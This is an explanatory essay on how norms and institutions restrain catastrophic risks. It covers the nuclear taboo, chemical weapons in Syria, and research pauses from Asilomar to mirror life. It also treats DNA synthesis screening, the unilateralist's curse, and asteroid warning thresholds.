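*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the development of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalization. A norm emerges when committed people, whom the paper calls norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments to adopt it. One example is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues then had to convince army commanders that protecting the wounded and their medics was compatible with winning wars.

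If enough states accept a norm, others quickly follow in a cascade, even without pressure from their own citizens. Governments join because they want to seem legitimate, fit in with other states and be well thought of. It took more than 80 years, from 1848 to 1930, for the first 20 states to give women the vote, and about 48 more did so in the next 20 years. In the last stage, internalization, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it, just as few governments today discuss whether slavery might be useful.

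Finnemore and Sikkink estimated that a norm cascade rarely starts before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, but they could not explain why it starts or predict when. Many norms never get that far. It also matters which states join. Britain and France, which both made landmines, probably helped the landmine ban spread by backing it in 1997. More than 70 countries, over a third of the total, have joined the 2017 treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons, but none of them has nuclear weapons. The number of members is a poor guide to this norm's strength because only the nine nuclear-armed countries could break a rule against nuclear use.

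### What American officials said in private

Tannenwald studied the United States, which has considered or threatened nuclear use more often than any other country. Most of the evidence comes from four wars in which the enemy could not strike back with nuclear weapons. If fear of retaliation were the only restraint, American leaders should have felt free to use them.

In 1945, most officials who knew about the atomic bomb assumed the United States would use it as soon as it was ready, and the few who had doubts had to argue against the plan. Conventional bombing had already destroyed whole cities. After the war, 80% of Americans surveyed approved of the atomic attacks.

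By the Korean War, five years later, attitudes had changed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, gave military reasons against using the bomb, including a small stockpile and a lack of good targets. Diplomats also warned that the world had come to see it as a "peculiar monster". When President Truman implied at a press conference in November 1950 that he was considering its use, the British prime minister hurried to Washington.

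The next president, Eisenhower, wanted to treat nuclear weapons like any others. In March 1953 he agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the "tabu" on them "would have to be destroyed". Dulles complained that the country was spending vast sums on weapons that world opinion prevented it from using. Both men were speaking in secret meetings, with no public to impress or enemy to frighten, so their remarks show that they saw the taboo as a real obstacle.

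Even so, the Korean War is weaker evidence for a taboo than these remarks suggest. In May 1953 Eisenhower's National Security Council approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China, including the use of nuclear weapons. The fighting ended that summer, before anyone had to decide whether to carry out the plan. Tannenwald concludes only that the taboo discouraged casual use of nuclear weapons, which gave other events time to end the war.

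The United States accepted defeat in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, although its opponent had none. Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, said he had privately advised both presidents never to use nuclear weapons first, contrary to official policy. In 1965 the weapons scientist Samuel Cohen tried to interest State Department planners in designs that used a nuclear explosion only to propel metal projectiles or conventional explosives. In one version, the explosion would have occurred inside the United States. All the planners rejected the idea, which suggests that they objected to any nuclear explosion in war, whatever damage it did.

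Richard Nixon had no scruples about using nuclear weapons, so the norm restrained him only through other people's opposition. In 1969 his staff drew up a plan to escalate the Vietnam War that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes, and he cancelled it after huge antiwar protests. Tannenwald sees little reason to think that he would have held back if he could have used the weapons secretly.

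During the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied ships in the region carried nearly 1,000 nuclear weapons, and the desert offered suitable targets. American officials hinted that the United States might use these weapons, but President George H. W. Bush had already decided privately not to respond with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones.

Some evidence would have counted against Tannenwald's theory, though it could seem to fit any evidence because it treats both McNamara's belief that nuclear use was wrong and Eisenhower's wish to get rid of the taboo as support. If officials in 1953 or 1965 had discussed the bomb as they did in 1945, with little mention of morality or world opinion, there would be no reason to think a norm had developed.

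### Deterrence, usefulness or caution

The best-known rival explanation is deterrence, in which leaders hold back because they fear retaliation. It explains well why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other from the late 1950s onwards, but not why Britain used no nuclear weapons against Argentina in 1982 or why the Soviet Union used none in Afghanistan. It also leaves unclear why Argentina was willing to fight a nuclear power. Perhaps its leaders were confident that Britain would not use the bomb.

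Nuclear weapons may also have gone unused because they are seldom useful. They can contaminate ground that an army wants to occupy, and precise conventional weapons can now do many of the same jobs. This is a strong explanation for why the United States didn't use them in the Gulf War, which it expected to win without them. Tannenwald replies that governments developed conventional alternatives partly because they already regarded nuclear weapons as a last resort. That may be true, but armies also want precise weapons for other reasons.

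The political scientist T. V. Paul prefers to call the non-use of nuclear weapons a tradition. In his account, leaders hold back because they worry that a nuclear strike would ruin their country's reputation and set a precedent that others might follow, even if they don't think it wrong. The longer the tradition lasts, the more attention a breach would attract, but a government could still abandon it in an emergency.

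| Explanation | What officials would say in private | When restraint would be most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Using the weapon is wrong, or the world thinks it is | When officials and the public come to see it as an ordinary weapon |
| Deterrence | The enemy or its allies could strike back | When nobody can retaliate |
| Lack of usefulness | Other weapons would work as well | When only a nuclear weapon can destroy an important target |
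| Prudential tradition | We would set a precedent and lose trust | When the immediate gain seems greater than the long-term loss |

The best test of a norm against nuclear use would be a case in which a leader had a great deal to gain from a nuclear strike and no retaliation to fear, but still refused. The wars in Korea and Vietnam come closest. Some generals believed that nuclear weapons would have helped, and deterrence explains little of the US decision not to use them, although officials did worry about a wider war with China.

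A taboo is much harder to distinguish from a prudential tradition. Cohen's audience may have thought any nuclear explosion immoral, or may have worried that even a harmless one would make the next one easier. Private records are the best way to tell these motives apart, but people often have both.

 *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025) objects more broadly that scholars who sort explanations into "rationalist" and "normative" overlook the different mechanisms within each group.

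### What survey experiments found

If there were a strong taboo against using nuclear weapons, we might expect ordinary people to reject them even when they work better than the alternatives. Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested this on Americans in *Atomic Aversion*. They described a terrorist group building a nuclear bomb in a remote laboratory and asked whether the United States should destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear weapons. They varied the strike's chance of success between groups of respondents.

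When nuclear and conventional strikes each had a 90% chance of success, about 19% of people preferred the nuclear strike. That share rose to 39% when the conventional strike's chance fell to 70%, and to just over half when it fell to 45%. Most people therefore had some aversion to nuclear weapons, but many set it aside when a nuclear strike was more likely to succeed. The researchers concluded that the aversion had few features of a taboo.

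Sagan and Valentino published a harsher test in 2017. Respondents read that Iran had attacked the United States, and that winning the ground war would kill 20,000 American soldiers but a nuclear strike on an Iranian city could end the war. About 56% preferred the strike when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% when it would kill 2 million. Support was about 67% for a conventional bombing that would kill 100,000. The 11-point difference between the two attacks that would kill 100,000 is a rough measure of how much respondents objected to the nuclear weapon itself.

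For *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Slovic, Peterson and colleagues gave the same story to 2,957 Americans in 2024 and varied the number of soldiers at risk. The table shows the lowest and highest levels of support for a strike that would save all the soldiers.

| Expected American deaths without a strike | Support for killing 100,000 civilians | Support for killing 2 million civilians |
|---|---|---|
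| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 35.9% |

Even when only 100 soldiers were at risk, more than 20% chose a nuclear strike. Support depended heavily on attitudes to punishment. Among people who favoured harsh measures on issues such as the death penalty and border control, more than 40% would have killed 100,000 or 2 million civilians to save the 100 soldiers. Women were more willing than men to use nuclear weapons whenever the scenario included a number of American deaths, but less willing when it didn't.

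Slovic and colleagues also showed people both strikes side by side. Total support for a nuclear attack rose among those who had first seen only the strike that would kill 2 million, because some now chose the smaller one as a lesser evil. Support hardly changed among those who had first seen the smaller strike. If presidents react similarly, the list of options their staff prepare could affect the decision.

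These results count against the idea that most Americans find nuclear use unthinkable. They do not show that Americans are eager for it, since support in the 2024 surveys never exceeded 50%. The results are also not good evidence that the norm strengthened between 2017 and 2024, because Slovic and colleagues recruited equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats from a website that pays people to answer surveys, so their sample may differ from the earlier one.

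Researchers have found similar attitudes elsewhere. Sagan, Valentino and Janina Dill surveyed the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and found many people in all four willing to support nuclear use. Joshua Schwartz ran experiments in the United States and India that varied which country used the weapon. Schwartz reports in Lawfare that between 37% and 54% of respondents supported nuclear use by a foreign country, and that support was no lower for an ally's strike than for one by their own government. Tannenwald and Paul both expect leaders to fear condemnation abroad, and these results cast some doubt on that. However, none of the targets in Schwartz's scenarios had nuclear weapons, and people in countries without them might react differently.

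### Why the public is a poor guide to leaders

Surveys could reveal something about leaders because leaders may share the public's instincts and because their need for public support may limit what they can do. Both links are weak. Presidents have advisers, secret information and responsibility for the result, whereas survey respondents spend a few minutes on a fictional scenario. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) criticise such scenarios for leaving out real political stakes and context.

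Public opinion would also change during a real crisis. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* points out that the Joint Chiefs gave no advice in Sagan's fictional scenarios, and that foreign policy experts would probably speak out against a real proposal. Their objections could reduce support, but a president's appeal for unity could increase it.

The historical records suggest another reason for caution, which is that Dulles felt constrained by what he believed about world opinion, and that belief could have restrained him even if it was wrong. A leader who reads the recent surveys might feel less constrained. Reid Pauly studied more direct evidence, the records of Cold War games in which American officials and experts acted out crises. The players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Like survey respondents, they knew the crisis wasn't real, but they were much closer to the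 people who would decide whether to use the weapons.

### What the chemical attacks in Syria revealed

No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so it is unknown how well the norm against their use would survive a violation. The norm against chemical weapons has been broken, including on 21 August 2013, when rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus and killed hundreds of people, perhaps more than 1,400. President Obama had called chemical attacks a "red line" a year earlier. He prepared to bomb Syria, then accepted a plan under which the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

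Further chemical attacks followed, and the United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018. A norm is a belief about how people ought to behave, and people can break one that they and others still accept, so the chemical attacks do not by themselves show that the norm failed. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore look for evidence of norms in how governments justify their actions. The United States, for example, felt obliged to explain why it still needed landmines in Korea, which suggests that it recognised a norm against them.

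Syria's government denied the attacks, and Russia blamed rebels or called the evidence fake. Neither claimed that a government may gas its opponents. Like the spies who bug embassies, they broke the rule or excused a breach of it without openly disputing it. Other governments also reacted more strongly than they had in 1988, when Iraq killed up to 5,000 people with chemical weapons in the Kurdish town of Halabja and faced no military response.

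This evidence supports the norm's existence but is weak evidence of its power. Governments risk little by denying that they used chemical weapons, and the penalties did not stop the Syrian government, which remained in power until rebels overthrew it in December 2024. Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) notes that opposition forces also used chemical weapons, and that international bodies failed to hold those responsible to account promptly. The response also illustrates Tannenwald's permissive effects, since Western governments did not bomb Syria's government over the several hundred thousand people killed by bullets and ordinary bombs in the same war.

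A norm can also weaken through smaller breaches. Inspectors have found evidence of repeated use of riot control agents, such as tear gas, in the war in Ukraine. Police may use these, but the Chemical Weapons Convention bans them as a method of warfare. Dutch and German intelligence agencies say Russia is using a wider range of chemicals there. Rhodes and Kemp judged in 2019 that the norms against chemical and biological weapons were still strong despite some challenges, but more recent events make that harder to say about chemical weapons. The norm against using nuclear weapons might survive a first violation, but that would be little comfort if the violation started a nuclear war.

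### Recent threats and talk of testing

Russia has repeatedly made nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine, and in November 2024 it revised its official doctrine to allow nuclear use in more circumstances. The Global Challenges Foundation reports that officials across the nine nuclear-armed states increasingly use provocative nuclear language. American leaders also made nuclear threats throughout the Cold War. Each threat requires listeners to believe that nuclear use is possible, and repeated threats may make it seem more normal.

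Russia has not carried out its threats, even when its army retreated from the city of Kherson in November 2022. All four explanations can account for this. Russian leaders may have feared international condemnation, or the severe consequences that American officials had privately warned of. They may have doubted that a nuclear strike would help their troops, or worried about losing China's support. Also in November 2022, the G20 countries, including Russia, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises had said that January that a nuclear war must never be fought. Reuters reported that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders declared the same at their Shenzhen summit in November 2026. Such statements show that leaders still want to be seen to accept the norm, whereas Eisenhower and Dulles privately did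 not.

Leaders calling nuclear weapons ordinary would be a clearer sign that the norm against using them is weakening. So far, most threats have relied on the idea that these weapons are uniquely terrible and that only an extreme danger could justify using them.

The related norm against nuclear test explosions may be in more immediate danger. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the United States to resume nuclear testing, which it had stopped in 1992. Only North Korea had openly carried out nuclear test explosions this century, and the UN Security Council had condemned and sanctioned the country for them. Within days, Trump's energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions, but President Putin told his officials to draw up proposals for possible Russian tests.

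A country could resume nuclear testing without becoming more willing to use nuclear weapons in war. But a test by the United States or Russia would probably weaken the norm against testing more than North Korea's tests did, because other nuclear powers would find it easier to follow their example. In 2023, Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests and said it would test only if the United States did so first.

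## Restraint and review within research

The norm against nuclear use applies to weapons that governments already have. Researchers can sometimes act earlier, by deciding not to make something dangerous or by letting others check each step towards it. Most of this restraint is not based on a treaty.

### Where a project can be stopped

A risky project passes several people who could stop it or make it safer, and their powers differ a great deal.

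| Point | Who decides | Sanction | How people can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of project | The researcher | Colleagues' disapproval | Another group takes up the idea |
| Funding conditions | The funder | Loss of present and future grants | Private or foreign money |
| Institutional review | A committee at the university or company | Refusal, or discipline by the employer | Understating the risk, or moving elsewhere |
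| Laboratory safety | The laboratory's head and safety officers, often under a regulator | Closure, fines or loss of a licence | Working where the rules are lax |
| Screening of DNA orders | The supplier | A refused order | A supplier that does not screen |
| Publication | Authors and editors | Rejection, and occasionally export-control law | Another journal, or the internet |
| Collective pause | The researchers who join | Damage to reputation | Not joining, or leaving |

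Restraint is easiest early in a project, when a researcher can drop a risky idea with little loss and usually without anyone else hearing of it. By the time a paper reaches a journal, the experiment is over and the dangerous material already exists, so an editor can only limit who learns how to repeat the work. Laboratory safety measures make accidents less likely but don't stop someone else from misusing the results.

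In July, the United States Government (2026) combined several of these points in a policy that bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers work that makes a biological agent more dangerous, for example by helping it spread, and that could seriously harm society. Researchers who apply for federal money must state in writing whether their project might qualify. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at their institution helps assess it, and a single national body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. The national body can also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers reported no such risk.

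Researchers who unexpectedly find that their work is banned must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and up to five years of federal life-sciences funding, which could total $1 billion for a university that receives $200 million a year. A start-up with private investors has no such grants to lose, and the policy merely encourages organisations without federal funding to follow similar procedures. The government acknowledges that stopping all privately funded work would require a new law.

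CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the planned implementation date. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, is keeping projects it had already flagged paused until it has its own rules, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Infectious-disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) worry that the ban could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy still allows developing essential medical products, so their objection applies mainly to more basic research, such as studies of how animal viruses adapt to people.

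### Asilomar and the rules that followed

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter urging colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Nobody knew whether an ordinary gut bacterium could become dangerous if it carried genes from, say, a tumour virus. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, and that laboratories should keep postponing the most dangerous ones.

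As far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed the pause, which lasted about seven months. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based on the recommendations, and institutions had to follow them to receive NIH funding. Martin Cline, a researcher in Los Angeles, violated the guidelines in 1980 when he treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. He lost his post as head of a division and some of his federal grants as a result.

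Private companies were free to ignore the NIH guidelines, though most promised to follow them. Congress considered more than a dozen bills to regulate the research and passed none, partly because scientists lobbied against them. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 because years of experiments had given no sign of the feared harm. That is reassuring about recombinant DNA, but there may have been no disaster to prevent, so Asilomar can't be used to show that a pause prevents disasters. The pause was also easy to keep because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them relied on public money, and they lost only a few months.

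### The influenza pause

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. The NIH had funded both. The main public dispute began only when the papers reached journals. That December an American advisory board recommended leaving the details out of the papers, and in January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in such work.

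The advisory board reversed its position in March after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers had appeared by the end of June. The Dutch government had insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his paper to the journal, a rare use of legal force to control publication. The researchers extended their pause, then ended it in January 2013, after about a year, because they thought governments had had enough time to set rules. American-funded teams had to wait a little longer, until the US government had set its rules.

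Those who joined kept to the restraint, but it began after the experiments that had caused the alarm. Later controls came from the government. Reason (2025) lists a 2014 pause in federal funding for some work on influenza, SARS and MERS, a 2017 framework that let funding resume after a risk review, and new rules in 2024. It notes that critics have long thought these measures failed to restrict the most dangerous experiments. The NIH exempted 10 of the 21 projects it had halted in 2014, which gives the critics some support, although an exemption may simply mean that a project was less risky than its description suggested.

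### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for instance with fine particles high in the atmosphere. It could shift rainfall in ways that harm some countries, and temperatures would rise fast if it stopped abruptly after masking a lot of warming. Rhodes and Kemp list it among the problems that international governance largely or completely neglects.

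The main international text is a decision of October 2010 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty to protect nature. It invites governments to ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it, with an exception for small studies in controlled settings. The decision is not binding, although the treaty is, and the United States has never joined the treaty.

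SPICE, a publicly funded British project, planned to pump about 150 litres of water through a hose to a balloon one kilometre up. The water was harmless, but the test would have helped engineers design equipment for spraying particles. Campaign groups objected, and the funders postponed the test in September 2011 to allow more public consultation. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled the test, citing the lack of rules for such research and a patent application by people involved in the project. A Harvard team later planned a balloon flight in Sweden, called it off in 2021 after the Indigenous Saami and others protested, and gave up the project in 2024.

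So university researchers held back from most outdoor tests for about a decade. In 2022 a small American company, Make Sunsets, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking permission. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate, but Mexico announced a ban within weeks of the news. The informal pressure that had stopped a careful, publicly funded team from spraying water did not stop a start-up from releasing sulphur dioxide. Since then, Tennessee and Florida have outlawed geoengineering, while a British government agency committed about £57 million in 2025 to research that includes small outdoor experiments.

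### The call not to create mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses one form for its DNA and one for its proteins. A mirror organism would be made entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, concluded that nobody should create such organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

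They recommended that funders refuse to support work with that aim, and that governments prevent the production of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They wanted no new limits on making individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

Some of the group were arguing against their own earlier plans. Two of them write in Think Global Health that some of the signatories had spent years working towards mirror life. Governments had paid for some of this work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million in 2019 to two universities to design and "safely deploy" mirror cells. Ornes recounts in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that the funder Open Philanthropy started paying the biologist Kevin Esvelt in the same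 year to study biosecurity problems, including mirror life.

Institutions have responded to the warning with varying firmness. Renaissance Philanthropy announced in November 2025 that it would not fund research towards mirror organisms, and several other American funders have taken similar positions. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) contrasts them with Britain's main public research funder, which only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The US National Academies held a workshop. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, and *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for clear "red lines" and suggests a dedicated global forum. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) accepts that catastrophic harm is plausible but sets no rule.

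The firmest step so far is the US policy of July 2026, which explicitly counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research. The US government, which funded the design of mirror cells in 2019, now refuses to fund their creation.

*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) reports that nobody had created mirror life as of November 2026. But this is little evidence of how strong the restraint is, because nobody knows how to create it, most estimates put it 10 to 30 years away, and the signatories know of no group that is still trying. Harder choices about its components will come sooner. One such component is the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that assembles proteins in a cell. It could make mirror medicines cheaper to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the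 Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland that he would rather nobody made a mirror ribosome, but could accept it if nobody then put it into a cell.

Scientists also disagree about how dangerous mirror life would be. The biochemist David Perrin points out in BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should still work. Laboratories can test these claims without making anything close to a mirror bacterium, and Fady's organisation offers grants for such experiments. Specialists are divided on whether to prohibit research that aims to create mirror organisms. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports a workshop poll in which 27% were in favour of a prohibition, 31% against and 42% unsure.

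### How the four cases compare

| Case | Did restraint hold? | For how long? | Did funders or the state stand behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, as far as anyone knows | About seven months, then graded rules | Yes, the NIH from 1976, but Congress passed no law |
| Influenza transmission | Yes, among those who joined | About a year | Not at first, then US funding rules |
| Solar geoengineering | Mostly at universities, but not at a start-up | About a decade | Weakly, and some governments now fund outdoor tests |
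| Mirror life | Yes, though nobody is yet able to break it | Two years so far | Several funders, and the US government since July 2026 |

Restraint was most orderly when the people who could break it depended on funders who supported it. Recombinant DNA research in the 1970s required a well-equipped laboratory and usually public money, whereas anyone can buy a weather balloon. If that explains the difference, restraint on mirror life should hold while the work stays expensive and weaken as private laboratories become able to afford it.

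Four cases are too few to establish this, and they are not a fair sample. People remember Asilomar because colleagues listened to Berg and the others. A call for a pause that everyone ignored would probably not have become famous, so the record makes voluntary restraint look more reliable than it is.

### From industry practice to legal duty in DNA screening

Researchers can order DNA from companies that make it from a digital sequence. In 2006 a journalist from *The Guardian* had a fragment of smallpox DNA sent to a private address. In 2009 several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to compare orders with the sequences of dangerous pathogens. If an order raises concern, the supplier checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA, and can refuse the order.

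Governments then gradually adopted the practice. The United States issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023 to cover more kinds of dangerous sequence. In 2024 it announced a framework that would require federally funded researchers, from April 2025, to buy only from suppliers that screen. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites an estimate that this condition would cover roughly three quarters of American demand, so a supplier that refused to screen would lose most of its market. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline. Britain published its own guidance in October 2024.

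By April 2026, lawmakers in the European Union, New Zealand and the US Congress were considering bills to make screening compulsory, but none had become law. Export controls already require some screening indirectly. Members of the Australia Group require export licences for the genetic material of listed pathogens, and a supplier can hardly comply without checking what it is sending. Domestic rules can be narrower. Singapore's export law covers synthetic genes, for example, but its law on domestic use lists only natural pathogens.

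Voluntary screening is uneven. In a 2024 test, researchers at MIT obtained fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 36 of 38 suppliers. Screening takes staff time and delays orders, so a company that skips it can charge less. Suppliers that already screen would therefore benefit from a law requiring it, just as an AI company that already pays for safety tests would benefit from a law requiring those. Lawsuits are a poor substitute because a company worth $50 million cannot lose more than that, however many people an attack kills, and a court might blame only the attacker.

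A legal duty would still leave two problems. First, laboratories can now make short pieces of DNA on their own benchtop machines, so the sequences may not be screened unless the manufacturer builds screening into the machine. Second, most screening relies on lists of known pathogens, and AI tools can help design harmful sequences that are not on any list. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, argues more generally that regulators should look at what an engineered system does and where people will use it, because categories based on particular organisms or sequences fit new designs badly. This approach is sensible, but a supplier with thousands of orders a week needs an automated test, and reliable tests of function are still under development.

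### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten independent groups could each carry out an experiment that would do more harm than good. Each group weighs the evidence honestly but has a 5% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40%. With 20 groups, it would be about 64%.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Nobody in the example is reckless, but the outcome depends on whichever group is most optimistic about the experiment. The more groups there are, the more likely that one of them is badly wrong.

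Review and voting both help a great deal when people make their mistakes independently. On that assumption, if each group also needs approval from a reviewer who makes the same mistake 5% of the time, its chance of wrongly going ahead falls to 0.25%, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so falls to about 2.5%. If the groups bound themselves to a majority vote, at least six would have to be wrong, which would happen about three times in a million. A reviewer or a vote adds much less when researchers trained together and read the same papers, because they will often be wrong together.

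A pause reduces the risk only from the groups that observe it. If nine of the ten groups do, the risk falls from 40% to the 5% that comes from the tenth. But the group that stays out is unlikely to be typical. If it is more confident than the rest and has a 30% chance of going ahead, the pause removes much less of the danger than nine-in-ten participation suggests.

Requiring everyone's consent can also block worthwhile experiments. If such an experiment needs the consent of all ten groups, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, there is a 40% chance that at least one blocks it. Supporters of geoengineering research could say that this happened to SPICE. A rule that gives everyone a veto therefore suits only experiments whose possible harm is much greater than their possible benefit. Creating mirror bacteria fits that description if Adamala and colleagues are right, because chemists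 can make useful mirror molecules without the bacteria.

### Should scientists govern themselves?

Speed is a good reason to let researchers begin setting limits. The NIH guidelines appeared less than two years after Berg's letter, while members of the Biological Weapons Convention have failed for three decades to agree on inspections. Scientists are also often the only people who can foresee a problem. No parliament would have identified mirror bacteria as a risk by itself, and a law written without chemists might have banned harmless mirror molecules along with the organisms.

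But the same scientists gain papers, grants and sometimes patents from the work they are judging. Sebastian Oehm, a co-author of the mirror-life warning, also co-founded a company that explores mirror proteins, so he has a stake in where research should stop. He argues that it should stop well short of a mirror bacterium, which suggests that a stake doesn't always make people lenient. It is still a reason to have someone without a stake check the decision.

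Participation is often narrow as well. The organisers of Asilomar left deliberate misuse off the agenda, although germ weapons were an obvious concern. When Harvard planned a new recombinant DNA laboratory in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments and appointed a panel of residents to study the question. The panel let the research proceed with some extra safeguards, so outside review does not necessarily stop research. Scientists from nine countries wrote the warning about mirror life, and WHO stresses the need to involve low- and middle-income countries, which could suffer disproportionate harm.

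The lone dissenter is the hardest problem for self-governance. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes that scientists and funders first make voluntary commitments on mirror bacteria, and that governments follow with stronger measures. This makes sense while the work is too difficult for a single laboratory, provided that governments act before that changes. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe told Ireland that many scientists and officials initially think self-regulation may be enough, but that many experts found current rules insufficient after her team took them through plausible scenarios.

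In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, although the organisers of an international summit had said three years earlier that it would be irresponsible to proceed. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, but only after the babies had been born. A prison sentence would also come too late if a dissenter released a pathogen.

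## Monitoring, assessment and strategic advice

People who want to prevent a catastrophe have to find the danger early and tell someone who can act on it. Astronomers track asteroids, panels of scientists assess climate change and AI, civil servants keep lists of national risks, and researchers advise governments and foundations. This work usually lowers a risk only if someone else responds to it.

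### From observation to a lower risk

Knowledge lowers a risk in five steps. Someone observes a sign of danger, such as a moving point of light in a telescope image. Analysts work out what it means, for example a 1% chance of an impact in eight years. The finding reaches a person with the power to act. That person makes a different decision because of it. Finally, the decision makes the harm less likely or less severe. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of observations would end up lowering a risk (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

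Failures at different steps need different remedies. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, describe COVID-19 as a disaster that experts had widely predicted and governments had ignored. New Zealand's pandemic plan, like many others, concentrated on influenza, although SARS had already shown that coronaviruses were dangerous. Its decision-makers had not considered closing the border, which proved to be one of their most effective measures. More research on viruses would not have fixed this, because the failure came at a later step.

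In 2003, David Cash and colleagues, who studied how people use science in fields such as farming and water management, argued that information is most likely to influence decisions if it is salient, credible and legitimate. Salient information is relevant to a choice decision-makers face and reaches them while they can still make it. Credible information rests on evidence and methods they trust. Legitimate information comes from a process they consider fair, with room for interests like their own. Improving one quality can damage another. A panel with experts from every country may seem fairer to governments, but it will probably take longer to report and may finish too late to inform the decision.

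In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share beliefs about what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what policy should achieve. He thought such networks have most influence when politicians are unsure what their interests require, and when members hold posts in ministries and international bodies. Haas believed this had happened before the Montreal Protocol, when atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials pressed for strict controls on CFCs. But governments can appoint experts who already agree with them, so scientists inside a ministry may not have changed its policy.

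### The asteroid warning system

Asteroid defence is the clearest case of advice with an agreed route to governments. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories, space agencies and individual astronomers who find and track asteroids. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together space agencies that could help send a spacecraft to study or deflect one. Both were set up in 2014 after a UN committee endorsed the idea. IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017) sets out three thresholds for action.

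| Action | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning network issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
| Countries start to prepare on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| Space agencies start to plan possible missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

The two groups chose 1% as a compromise between alarming people too often and warning them too late. They set the 20-metre limit after an asteroid of about 18 metres exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and did surprising damage. If astronomers estimate the odds well, about 99 of every 100 asteroids with a 1% chance of impact will miss, so a warning about an asteroid that later misses is usually not a mistake.

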